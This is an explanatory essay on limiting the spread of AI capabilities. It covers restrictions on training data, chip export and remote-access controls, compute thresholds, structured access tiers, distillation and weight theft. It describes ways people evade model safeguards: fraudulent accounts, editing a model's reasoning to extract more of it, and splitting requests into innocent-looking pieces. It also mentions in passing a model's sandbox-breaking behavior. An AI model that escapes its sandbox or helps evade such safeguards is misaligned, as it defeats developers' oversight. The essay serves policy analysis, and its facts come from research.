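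People developing vaccines need the same data, and access controls could delay their work. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines how the proposed levels would have worked in the first days of the pandemic. The outbreak exception would prevent some delays, but only once officials have recognised an outbreak. A laboratory preparing for a virus that hasn't yet spread would still have to apply. Fixed deadlines are essential to the proposal because committees that control access to human genetic data in the United States can take months to decide.

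Some scientists have also decided that their work requires viral data. The developers of the *Protein Set Transformer*, a model for studying viruses, trained it on such data and judged the risk low, partly because only 0.2% of the viruses they used infect humans. Their reasoning may well be sound, but their decision shows that one developer's choice to exclude data doesn't bind others. *The time window before biological AI spreads* points out that keeping data private also makes it hard for outsiders to tell what a model trained on them can do.

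A sufficiently capable model might also work out what its developer left out of the training data. The protein experiments give this worry only limited support. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion weights, the filtered ones improved 99% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting mutations in non-viral proteins but only 36% as much for viral proteins, so general skill alone didn't make up for the missing data. But when the researchers fine-tuned the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which the filter would have allowed, its score on viral proteins rose by 63% of its original gap with the unfiltered model. The same fine-tuning also improved the unfiltered model, so the filtered model stayed behind.

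None of the models in these experiments had more than about 7 billion weights. It isn't clear that the gap would persist in a frontier model, which can search the scientific literature and reason about what it finds.

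## Restricting computing power and training software

Chips are much harder to copy than datasets, so people who want to restrict an input to AI development often choose computing power. This approach is known as compute governance.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) identifies four properties of computing power. It is detectable, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips in a large data centre that uses a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because a supplier can refuse to deliver chips. It is quantifiable, because an inspector can use the number of chips a company ran, and how long it ran them, to calculate the most computation they could have done, without seeing the data or the model. It is also supplied by few companies. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch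 firm ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits.

The group included OpenAI staff, and its members disagreed about which controls, if any, would be desirable. They warn that controls could expose private or commercial information and give too much power to whoever runs them. Their suggested safeguards include leaving small-scale computing alone, periodically reviewing the list of controlled technology, and using controls only for risks that justify acting before any harm occurs.

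### Export licences for chips

Since October 2022 companies have needed an American licence to send AI chips above a certain performance to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, tightened the limits a year later. BIS says the rules restrict China's ability to buy and make advanced chips. The exporter has to check the chip's performance, its destination and who owns the company receiving it, and BIS decides whether to grant a licence. The rules also apply to many foreign companies whose products depend on American technology.

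Licensing is in force, but the government keeps changing what it allows. The Trump administration has let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to Chinese customers case by case, but not its more advanced Blackwell chips. Nvidia says it has since stopped selling H200s under licence. The proposed AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to attach the act to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed.

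Chips can also reach China through other countries, so a new BIS rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says the rule also covers the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain preapproved companies.

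The rule also makes it harder for a company to design its own chip and pay someone else to manufacture it. In 2024, researchers who took apart a Huawei AI processor found a chip that TSMC had made for a different customer. Manufacturers now need a licence to deliver certain advanced chips to designers that BIS has neither approved nor authorised. The concentration of chip manufacturing matters here because BIS can watch a few factories much more easily than thousands of designers.

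### Checking who rents the chips

A company that can't buy chips may still be able to rent them. In the early 2020s Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, partly because data centres there were selling computing time to Chinese firms. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the chips stayed where the exporter had said they would and only the results went to China.

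The November rule is meant to stop this. An exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a restricted company. A company is restricted if it has its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. BIS doesn't check the data centre's customers itself, but it expects the exporter to keep records of how the data centre checks them, including who owns them directly or indirectly. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an exporter must treat a data centre's refusal to provide this information as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping. Data centres that already served such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to obtain a licence.

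The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which makes it roughly 15,800 units. The limit is therefore about 750 H100s, as The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) also reports.

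That is small for a frontier developer but large for most other purposes. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, 750 chips perform about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP a day. They could repeat the training of GPT-3 in 12 days and do just under 10^25 FLOP in a year. Training DeepSeek's V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours, which 750 similar chips could supply in about five months. A Chinese company can therefore rent enough computing power to train a model like V3 without triggering this control. Data centres that share a workload count as one, so a customer can't avoid the control by dividing a single training run among several of them.

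The rule may also face a challenge in court. BIS had previously advised that export rules didn't cover renting out computing power, because it was a service and nothing was shipped to the user. It had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it authority over such rentals, which suggests it doubted it already had that authority. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) makes both points. BIS now says that its 2023 rule already prohibited the practice, and its press release (BIS, 2026) presents the new rule as preventing companies from circumventing existing restrictions.

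*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites a broader proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim to make computing providers identify customers who develop advanced AI, much as banks identify their customers to prevent money laundering. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report foreigners who trained large models, but it hadn't finalized the rule when the administration changed a year later. The November 2026 rule is narrower because it depends on where the customer's owner is based, so a criminal group in Europe with no Chinese owner would pass the check.

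### Reporting large training runs

Governments can also ask developers to report any training run above a certain number of operations. A regulator can use the reports to decide which developers to examine, though reporting doesn't withhold computing power from anyone. The developer can estimate the number of operations in advance with the usual rule of thumb, and a cloud company can check the estimate against its records of how many chips the customer rented and for how long.

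The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a "systemic risk". The developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and then has extra duties to test the model, secure it and report serious incidents. It can try to persuade the Commission that its model doesn't pose such a risk. In the United States, a 2023 executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California uses the same threshold to decide which developers its frontier AI law covers.

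Ansari points out that the European and former American thresholds, along with Britain's voluntary approach, ignore the computing power used to run a model after training, known as inference. A developer can often get better answers from the same model by letting it reason for longer or by choosing the best of many attempts. Ansari suggests, with illustrative rather than measured figures, that an ability which takes 10^26 FLOP of training in one design might take only 10^24 in another that makes up the difference with inference. Chip controls apply to inference too, because running a model many times also requires chips.

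### Limits built into the chip

A manufacturer could also build a restriction into the chip that would still apply after the sale. Sastry and colleagues discuss several designs. A chip might exchange data at high speed with only a limited number of others, which would leave small clusters useful but make it hard to combine thousands of chips for one training run. The manufacturer or a regulator might be able to disable a chip remotely. Or a cluster might be designed to start a very large run only after several parties had each approved it with a digital key, so that no single company or government could authorize the run alone.

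These are still proposals, and some need basic research first. Like other digital locks, they can also be abused by whoever holds the keys. Someone who stole the keys to a remote switch could turn off an honest company's data centre, and a government with a legitimate set of keys might misuse them.

Congress is considering a simpler measure, the Chip Security Act, which would have the Commerce Department require a way of tracking advanced chips sent abroad. As drafted, it would allow tracking by inspections of the data centre, a statement from the company, or a signal from the chip. A signal can show the chip's maximum distance from a trusted server. The server sends the chip a question, the chip signs its answer with a secret key, and the server measures the round-trip delay. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds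 can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler could delay the answer to make a chip seem further away, but not closer.

The chip industry's trade association said in March 2026 that such requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's staff privately told him tracking is feasible. At the end of November Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its own tracking software, which weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible. The bill was part of the same defence package as the AI Overwatch Act and wasn't yet law in early December.

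The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes the bill as intended to catch chips that are sold legally and then diverted to China. The bill would do less about rented computing power, since a customer anywhere may be using a chip that correctly reports its location as Malaysia.

### The compute moat

All these controls rely on governments, but the cost of computing power can restrict access without any law. Shevlane calls this a "compute moat". If a model is too expensive for most people to train, the few developers who can afford it can decide who uses it and for what. Governments also have fewer developers to regulate. This doesn't require a monopoly, but every developer with a similar model has to protect it, because the moat stops working once one of them publishes its model's weights.

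GPT-3 is a useful test case for restricting computing power. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) estimates that training it cost at least $4.6 million at cloud prices. OpenAI described the model in May 2020 and kept the weights private. Connor Leahy, who had withheld his copy of GPT-2 the year before, wanted a public version of GPT-3 so that researchers with little money could study it. He helped lead EleutherAI, then a loose group of volunteers, in trying to build one.

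GPT-2 had fitted on a single chip, but GPT-3 was so large that the group had to split it across many machines. Leahy thought five to ten good engineers could manage that, but chips were harder to find. Google had been lending the group computing power, as it had for the copies of GPT-2, but couldn't spare enough for a model of this size, and by December 2020 the volunteers were ready to give up. Then CoreWeave, a former cryptocurrency-mining company that was moving into cloud computing, offered them a deal. The group would test hardware and work out what training such models required, and CoreWeave would buy the chips and let the group use them to train a model to give away. CoreWeave ordered hundreds of chips, but a worldwide shortage delayed them. EleutherAI released a model with 6 billion weights in the summer of 2021 and one with 20 billion in February 2022. GPT-3 had 175 billion, almost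 nine times as many as the larger of the two.

Organisations with more money were the first to share models of GPT-3's size. In May 2022 Meta offered one to researchers who applied for access. In July BigScience, an international research collaboration, published BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights that anyone could download. BigScience had trained it for nearly four months on 384 chips in a French public supercomputer.

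The need for so much computing power therefore delayed a public model of GPT-3's size by just over two years, compared with about six months for GPT-2. One OpenAI employee had expected "a year, at best". Part of the extra delay was luck, because it came from a chip shortage that OpenAI didn't cause. The model's size also reduced demand for a public copy. Leahy estimated that the hardware to run such a model would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so most people found it easier to pay OpenAI for access.

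The barrier didn't stop well-funded companies from following OpenAI with very large models, but most of them also kept their weights private, which is a large part of why the delay lasted. Another OpenAI employee expected the barrier to grow once training runs cost billions, since no cloud company would give away that much computing power. That seems right about volunteers, but a rich company could still train such a model and publish its weights.

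Judging by the number of weights also makes GPT-3 seem harder to match than it was. In February 2023 Meta reported that a model with only 13 billion weights did better than GPT-3 on most tests. Meta had trained it on a trillion tokens, which by the usual rule of thumb takes about 7.8 × 10^22 FLOP, a quarter of what GPT-3 needed.

### Training software

A builder with chips also needs software to divide the work among them, calculate the corrections to the weights and recover when a machine fails. Most of this software is public, including Meta's PyTorch, the most widely used library for training models, and Google's rival, JAX. Nvidia and Microsoft each released code that splits a large model across many chips, and EleutherAI combined the two. Nvidia and Microsoft had a commercial reason to share their code, since people who can train large models may buy Nvidia's chips or rent computing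 power from Microsoft.

Restricting these libraries now would achieve very little. Thousands of companies and universities have copies, and outsiders could maintain them if the original developers stopped. Adding a check that refuses dangerous training runs would not help either, because a user can delete it from the code. American export rules generally exempt openly published software. If the government removed that exemption, it would face the free-speech arguments raised in the encryption cases, and the restriction would stop being useful once a copy reached another country.

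Companies can restrict closed software. Nvidia, for example, controls the drivers and other programs that its chips depend on, and it can withhold updates or refuse support. The November export rule also covers software associated with the restricted chips. But these restrictions affect only people who use those chips, so they are best treated as part of controlling the hardware. Huawei has written its own software for its own chips, and a customer who switches to them no longer needs anything from Nvidia.

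Keeping a laboratory's training code private delays a competent rival only a little. AI systems that write code will probably shorten that delay, but they can't shorten the wait for chips in the same way.

### How efficiency erodes a threshold

A limit on computing power becomes weaker as chips and algorithms improve. Pilz and colleagues explain that better chips give a developer more operations for each dollar, and better algorithms give a more capable model for the same number of operations. They report that the operations per dollar of chips used for machine learning have doubled about every two years. Together, the two kinds of progress cut the cost of training an image classifier to a particular accuracy from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Two years after GPT-3, the company Mosaic claimed that it could match the model's performance for a tenth of the price.

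Only algorithms erode a threshold written in FLOP. A cheaper chip makes 10^26 operations affordable to more people, but the run still takes 10^26 operations and still crosses the threshold. If algorithms become g times more efficient each year, an ability that needs C₀ operations today will need

C₀ / g^t

after t years. The table shows what happens to an ability that now needs 10^26 FLOP.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | FLOP needed after one year | FLOP needed after two years | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough |
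|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 5.6 × 10^25 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 3.9 years |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 years |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.3 years |

Estimates of the gain vary a lot. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that the computing power needed for a given performance in language models had halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.8 times a year. Their 95% interval was five to 14 months, which corresponds to gains of about 5.3 to 1.8 times a year. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about four times a year in January 2025. A sixfold yearly gain is a little above the top of Ho's range. But Ho and colleagues studied models only up to 2023, before developers began relying heavily on reinforcement learning to teach models to reason, so their range may not fit the newest methods.

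The cost falls faster because chips also improve. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second and rents for an assumed $2 an hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million. If the price of an operation also halves over two years, reaching the same ability would then cost about $8 million with a threefold yearly gain and $2 million with a sixfold gain.

A regulator could lower the threshold every year to keep up. But the rules would then cover more and more developers, including companies building ordinary products and eventually university laboratories. The regulator would also have to know how quickly algorithms were improving, and AI laboratories don't publish much of what they discover.

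### Whether small developers catch up

As the cost of a given level of performance falls, more people can reach it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. The same progress also has a performance effect, meaning that anyone who keeps spending the same amount gets a better model. A laboratory that could afford to train the best model last year can train a better one this year, so the largest spenders usually discover new abilities first, including dangerous ones. Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing those spenders can address the most severe risks, at least for a time. Like Toner, they want governments to use that time to prepare defences.

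The leader's advantage shrinks if performance has a ceiling. Programs that recognise handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so extra computing power buys almost nothing there. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that language models may be heading the same way. They use a scaling law in which

loss = 1070 × (training compute)^(−0.155) + 1.7

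where 1.7 is the error that no amount of computing power removes. Their example has two developers who both begin with $1,000 for training. The small developer never spends more, while the leader spends about 3.6 times as much each year. Both get 1.4 times as many operations per dollar every year from better chips, and better algorithms make each operation worth 2.8 times as much.

With these numbers, the gap in loss grows to about 0.20 after a little more than three years and then narrows. By year ten the leader is spending over $300 million on a run, yet the gap is only about 0.09, because both are approaching the same minimum loss and the leader has less room left to improve. An older scaling law delays the peak to about ten years, but the losses still converge eventually. Gundlach and colleagues infer that limits on total computing power may not keep frontier abilities from spreading,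 and that regulators may have to look at data, algorithms and new research instead.

The evidence so far is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that cheap commercial models had come very close to the best ones on a standard test. But they compared the price of using the models, and a model that is cheap to use may have been very expensive to train. When they used the number of weights as a rough substitute for training cost, the gap seemed constant or even growing, though they call the data inconclusive.

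A small gap in loss may also correspond to a large gap in ability. Suppose one model gets each step of a task right 99% of the time and another 99.9%. On a task with 100 steps, where any mistake means failure, the weaker model succeeds 37% of the time and the stronger one 90%. Gundlach and colleagues find a similar pattern in their own model, where leaders keep their advantage longer on tasks with more steps. They acknowledge that their result may not hold for models trained by reinforcement learning or on data they generate themselves, because such models aren't just approaching the limits of predicting human text. Even a slight advantage may also decide a contest, such as one between an attacker's model and a defender's.

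Under the same assumptions, the small developer falls further behind in years even as the difference in loss shrinks. Its effective computing power grows by a factor of 3.9 a year and the leader's by a factor of 14, so it is about two years behind in year four, and in year ten it matches what the leader had just after year five. The delay can't grow forever, because by year 20 the leader would be spending more than $100 trillion on a single training run, but it stays constant once the leader's spending levels off. For someone preparing a defence against a particular ability, the delay matters more than the gap in loss.

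## Letting people use a model without possessing it

A developer can let other people use a model without giving them a copy. It keeps the weights on its own computers, which receive customers' requests over the internet and send back answers. Customers then don't need to train a model or have a cluster of chips, and the developer can decide who may use the model and what they may request.

Shevlane's case for this arrangement starts from the fact that a trained model is both information and a tool. People can copy, pass on and keep the file of weights, and whoever runs it on a suitable computer can use it to do useful work. Shevlane compares lending the tool to issuing a keycard, which opens certain rooms in a building and which the owner can cancel. Some biology laboratories already let customers use a dangerous tool, a DNA printer, without possessing it. Customers order the DNA they want,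 and the laboratory screens each order before printing it.

### Why leaving out a piece seldom works

A developer sharing facts can publish the harmless ones and withhold the rest, much as a sniffer dog tells the police whether a bag contains drugs without revealing what else is in it. A model is harder to divide because it is closer to a set of instructions, and the same weights produce both polite and offensive replies. No part of the file serves only harmful uses, so removing a part disables the model for everyone, unless people can replace what is missing.

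Microsoft's DialoGPT, the chatbot released without its last piece of code, had both problems. It was useless to anyone who didn't look for the missing code, and anyone who found a substitute had the complete chatbot, including its offensive replies. Shevlane acknowledges that people determined enough to find the code may be more responsible on average. This is a weak safeguard, because people with a harmful purpose can be determined too.

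Shevlane's argument seems right about general skills but too sweeping about specialised knowledge. The closest thing to a counterexample is Evo 2, the DNA model trained without data from viruses that infect animals and plants. Leaving out that data separated good uses from bad because the dangerous ability depended on it, although fine-tuning brought some of the ability back. A model that writes text has no such distinct body of data to leave out, since a convincing scam email takes the same skills as a convincing charity appeal.

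A developer can also share a model's outputs without sharing the model, as DeepMind did in 2020 when it gave biologists AlphaFold's predictions for proteins of the COVID-19 virus. The biologists got useful results without anyone getting a tool to misuse. But DeepMind had to choose which proteins to predict, and a developer can't make such choices for millions of customers with different questions.

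Even a well-chosen disclosure is hard to limit to its intended recipients. In early 2023 Meta sent the weights of its LLaMA language models to approved researchers. Within about a week somebody had posted them publicly, and Meta had no way to take them back.

### Controls on use and controls on copying

Shevlane calls lending a model under conditions "structured access", and it has two halves.

Use controls determine who may use the model, for what purpose and how much. A developer can build them into the software or into the procedure for getting access. For example, to prevent a model from giving medical diagnoses, the developer could remove medical text from the training data or turn away customers who want to offer diagnoses.

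Modification and reproduction controls prevent users from escaping the use controls by altering the model or building another like it. The developer keeps the weights and training code secret, protects them from theft, and limits how many answers each customer can collect. It can still allow some changes. From December 2021, GPT-3 customers could upload their own training examples, and OpenAI fine-tuned the model on its own servers without giving them the resulting model.

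A developer can also try to keep control of a model that runs on the user's own hardware. A self-driving car, for example, needs its model on board because it can't rely on an internet connection. Researchers have proposed encrypting the weights so that the model works only with a secret key, or adding extra weights that ruin the model if anyone changes them. Shevlane considers controlling a model this way much harder than keeping it on the developer's servers. He recounts that Amazon once deleted copies of *1984* from customers' Kindles after finding that it had no right to sell them. Amazon could do this only because its software controlled the device, and it couldn't have deleted copies that readers had saved elsewhere.

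### One request, step by step

Suppose a security analyst at a hospital wants Claude, Anthropic's model, to check whether an attacker could exploit a suspected flaw in the hospital's booking software. The rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* show how such a request would be handled.

**Identity.** The hospital first applies with its legal name, address and registration number. The person applying needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. The hospital must also confirm that it protects its accounts with more than a password.

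The hospital describes the security work it wants to use the model for. Approval covers only the hospital's own systems, so it would have to apply separately to offer testing of another hospital's software. An administrator then turns on access for the security team.

**Filters.** When the analyst sends the request, automatic classifiers check whether it falls within what Anthropic has approved. That includes confirming that a flaw is real, but not flooding the booking system with traffic until it stops working, whatever level of access the hospital has.

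A request that looks harmless can be part of a harmful series, so Anthropic also looks for patterns across requests. It generally requires members of the programme to let it retain their data for this purpose.

**Revocation.** If Anthropic sees activity that breaks its policies, it can narrow or withdraw the hospital's access at any time. The hospital keeps the answers it has already received but can't get any more.

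Each step can catch misuse that the others miss. Filters may block a request from a criminal with a convincing company registration, and monitoring may detect someone using an honest analyst's stolen password. But someone who passes the identity check, asks for permitted work and then uses the answer against another organisation could get through all five steps.

### Judging one use at a time

OpenAI's interface to GPT-3, which opened in 2020, was an early example of structured access. Customers could type into a web page or connect their own software to the model, but they needed OpenAI's approval to launch a product with it. OpenAI treated uses like extracting keywords from a document as generally safe, banned uses like spam, and judged sensitive uses, like writing social media posts, case by case.

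OpenAI could only decide whether to publish each version of GPT-2, but it could allow some uses of GPT-3, such as keyword extraction, and forbid others, such as spam. Shevlane calls this "risk disaggregation". Deciding use by use also led OpenAI to consider risks that had hardly come up for GPT-2, including sorting tweets by political opinion and extracting personal information from data.

OpenAI generally rejected products that were too open-ended, because a product that passed every request straight to GPT-3 would have let users get around the other rules. A chatbot that answered only mathematics questions would probably have been acceptable. Its developer could put a few sample questions and answers before each user's question, including a question about politics with a polite refusal. GPT-3 would tend to continue the pattern, and OpenAI could check that the samples remained in place.

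By March 2021 GPT-3 was producing 4.5 billion words a day, too many for anyone to read, so OpenAI relied on automatic tools to find misuse. These tools could check the text but not what people did with it. In the summer of 2020 Liam Porr, a student at Berkeley, persuaded a doctoral student with access to run his prompts, and posted the resulting self-help articles online as if a person had written them. One became the top post on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Porr stopped after about two weeks, before OpenAI had intervened. The articles looked like acceptable uses of GPT-3, and only the way he posted them was deceptive.

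### Correcting mistakes after release

In 1980 the British academic David Collingridge described a dilemma about controlling new technology. While a technology is new, people can still change how society uses it, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, its use is hard to change.

Structured access helps with both halves of the dilemma. The developer can see much of what people do with the model, so it learns about problems sooner. It can then change the rules for everyone at once, because nobody else has a copy. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 also let the company learn between stages, but it could not take back a version it had published.

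The game AI Dungeon shows how this can work. Players used GPT-3 to continue an adventure story, and in April 2021 it emerged that some of them were generating sexual stories about children. OpenAI had detected this through its monitoring and asked the game's developers to add a filter. An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that the problem was something of a surprise. The filter was clumsy, and players complained that it flagged phrases such as "8-year-old laptop".

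Revoking access only prevents future harm. It can't repair a hospital system that somebody has already broken into, or erase an article that thousands of people have read. A company may also hesitate to ban a use that its customers have built businesses on.

### Who can use the strongest models in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. The project began with about 50 participants, including Microsoft and Google, and Anthropic had admitted 150 more by early June, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Anthropic explained in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that a general release would need much better safeguards. It was difficult to make these both strong and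 precise, and neither Anthropic nor, as far as it knew, anyone else had developed them.

On 9 June Anthropic released a model of this class to the public anyway, accepting that its safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests. The public version, Fable 5, passed risky requests to a weaker model. Anthropic also offered the same model to a small group of defenders as Mythos 5, with some of these safeguards removed. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says the safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

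The company has since loosened these safeguards. In August it cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocked by about 85%, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Version 5.2, released in November, blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing than version 5.1. It still blocks penetration testing (simulated attacks that look for weaknesses), writing code that exploits flaws, and most biology research (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. Shevlane had this kind of correction in mind, though a company with paying customers will find it easier to loosen a filter than to tighten one.

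In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with an older scheme for security professionals and created three levels of access. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), the company tested the filters at different levels by having Claude Opus 5.5 attempt each of ten multi-stage hacking tasks five times. With no safeguards, the model succeeded 67.6% of the time, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) treats as the result for the highest level of access.

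| Access | Work it allows | Who can apply | Maximum users by default | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public models | Reviewing code, fixing known flaws, sorting security alerts | Anyone | None | 0 of 50 succeeded |
| Defense | Investigating attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | None | 4 of 50 succeeded |
| Red Team | Authorised simulated attacks and writing exploits | Organisations only | 75 | 34 of 50 succeeded |
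| Specialized | Authorised testing of power grids, flight systems and similar infrastructure | Organisations vetted with the US government | 25 | About 68% succeeded |

In the test, the filters blocked every attempt made without special access, each at the first prompt. A user who disguises a request or splits it into innocent-looking pieces would be a harder test. The filters blocked nothing at the Red Team level, so almost all the protection there comes from choosing the right users and watching what they do. That is why Anthropic requires organisations with this access to carry out background checks and use devices they control. A thief who took over such an account could use nearly all of the model's abilities until somebody noticed.

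Anthropic also offers Mythos 5.2 to business customers outside the programme through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws. Like the mathematics chatbot, it lets people benefit from a strong model without letting them ask it for anything they like. On 30 November the company extended access to verified US public-sector security teams (Anthropic, *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders*, 2026).

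OpenAI has a similar policy. The public version of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, refuses advanced cyber requests, and the company said in September that it would limit the full cyber functions to a small group of testers.

Giving defenders access first seems to have helped them find flaws. Anthropic says that Glasswing members found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. The figure is rough because it comes from a survey of only some members, who sorted their findings in different ways. It also includes flaws whether or not anyone has fixed them.

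### Copying a model through its answers

Structured access is meant to let people use a tool without obtaining information that would help them recreate it. But a model's answers can provide such information. In distillation, someone trains a second model on a large number of the first model's answers, so that it acquires some of the first model's abilities. The copy may lack the original's safeguards, and its owner can fine-tune it freely.

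In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 13 million of these to MiniMax and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The same month, Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at the reasoning of its Gemini models. These are the companies' own claims about their rivals, and outsiders can't easily check them.

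If the figures are right, the accounts averaged about 670 exchanges with Claude each, a number an ordinary customer could easily reach. A limit on each account would do little, then, unless Anthropic could also tell that the accounts were connected. Checking customers' identities helps by making it harder to open thousands of false accounts.

A rough calculation shows why distillation is attractive. Suppose each of the 16 million answers is 1,000 tokens long. At the current price of Fable 5.2, $40 per million tokens of output, they would cost about $640,000. Training a model with 70 billion weights on these 16 billion tokens would take

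6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.6 × 10^10) ≈ 6.7 × 10^21 FLOP

That is about 1% of the computing power needed to train such a model from scratch on 1.4 trillion tokens, and a thousand chips could do it in about five hours. The distiller still needs a good model to start from, but can often download one.

Developers can make a model's answers less useful for training. A list of the words the model considered, with the probability of each, reveals more about the model than the single word it chose, which is presumably why OpenAI's interface showed only GPT-3's top five predictions by default. When a model reasons at length, that reasoning is especially valuable, so developers often hide it or show only a summary. Anthropic now also stops users from editing Claude's earlier reasoning in a conversation, which distillers had done to extract more of it.

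Help Net Security reports Anthropic's claim that the defences in Fable 5.2 cut the amount of data distillers collected by 90% to 99%. Even a 99% cut may not be enough. It would reduce 16 million exchanges to 160,000, about as many as Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek. A distiller may also need very few exchanges. In early 2025 researchers at Stanford and elsewhere fine-tuned an open-weight model on 1,000 problems with reasoning from one of Google's models, and it then outperformed an early version of OpenAI's o1 in competition mathematics. The model they started with was already strong, so the examples probably mainly taught it to use what it already knew.

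Distillation can only copy what the interface lets through. If Fable refuses to write exploits, a distiller doesn't get examples of exploits, so controls on use also give some protection against copying. But a distiller can still copy general programming skill, which later fine-tuning could turn to hacking. A developer can't remove this risk entirely while selling useful answers, because answers that help customers solve problems can also help a model learn to solve them.

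### Theft of the weights

A thief who takes the weights gets the whole model at once, without having to reconstruct it from its answers. The developer can't cut off the thief's access or see how the thief uses the model.

In 2024 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, proposed five security levels for model weights, each meant to stop more capable thieves than the last. The first should stop amateurs, the second professional hackers who look for easy targets, the third organised criminal groups and dishonest employees, and the fourth ordinary operations by the most capable intelligence agencies. The fifth should stop those agencies even if they make the theft a top priority. RAND judged that no company could yet reach the fifth level, and that getting there would probably take years and help from governments.

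Many of the suggested measures are also used in other kinds of security. Companies can store the weights in fewer places, let fewer people reach them, require two people to approve sensitive actions, and hire outsiders to test the defences. Because the weights are such a large file, companies can also slow a theft by limiting how fast data may leave the computers that hold it. GPT-3's 175 billion weights take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, while the 4.5 billion words it produced each day in 2021 came to about 27 gigabytes of text. If OpenAI had capped outgoing data at 27 gigabytes a day, a thief would have needed about 13 days to send out the weights, even with no customers using the connection.

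Making a model widely available weakens some of these measures. Every data centre that runs the model needs a copy of the weights, and more engineers need access to keep it working, so a leak becomes more likely. The level of security a company needs also depends on whom it wants to stop. The third level might be enough to stop criminals, but a determined government could probably still steal the model.

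### Whether this gives developers too much power

Structured access lets a private company decide who may use a powerful technology, and the company has a commercial interest in that decision. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI now help decide which defenders get the best tools. A security firm that Anthropic turns down may lose business to one it accepts.

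Shevlane's main reply is that governments can regulate a company that has this control. Just as the law can bar shops from selling alcohol to children, it could bar AI companies from serving certain customers or allowing certain uses. Enforcement is also easier, since a regulator can inspect one company that sees how thousands of businesses use its model, instead of searching for everyone who has downloaded a copy. The EU's AI Act was still a draft when he wrote this, and he pointed out that the draft might not cover researchers who published a model without selling it. The final Act partly closed that gap by placing duties directly on developers of general-purpose models.

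He also questions whether publishing the weights would distribute power any better. Downloading a model lets people use it as they like but gives them no say in how others use it, and some people benefit much more than others. He suggests that the police would keep the power to arrest people even if handcuffs became widely available. Similarly, an employee can't use workplace surveillance software to monitor the boss.

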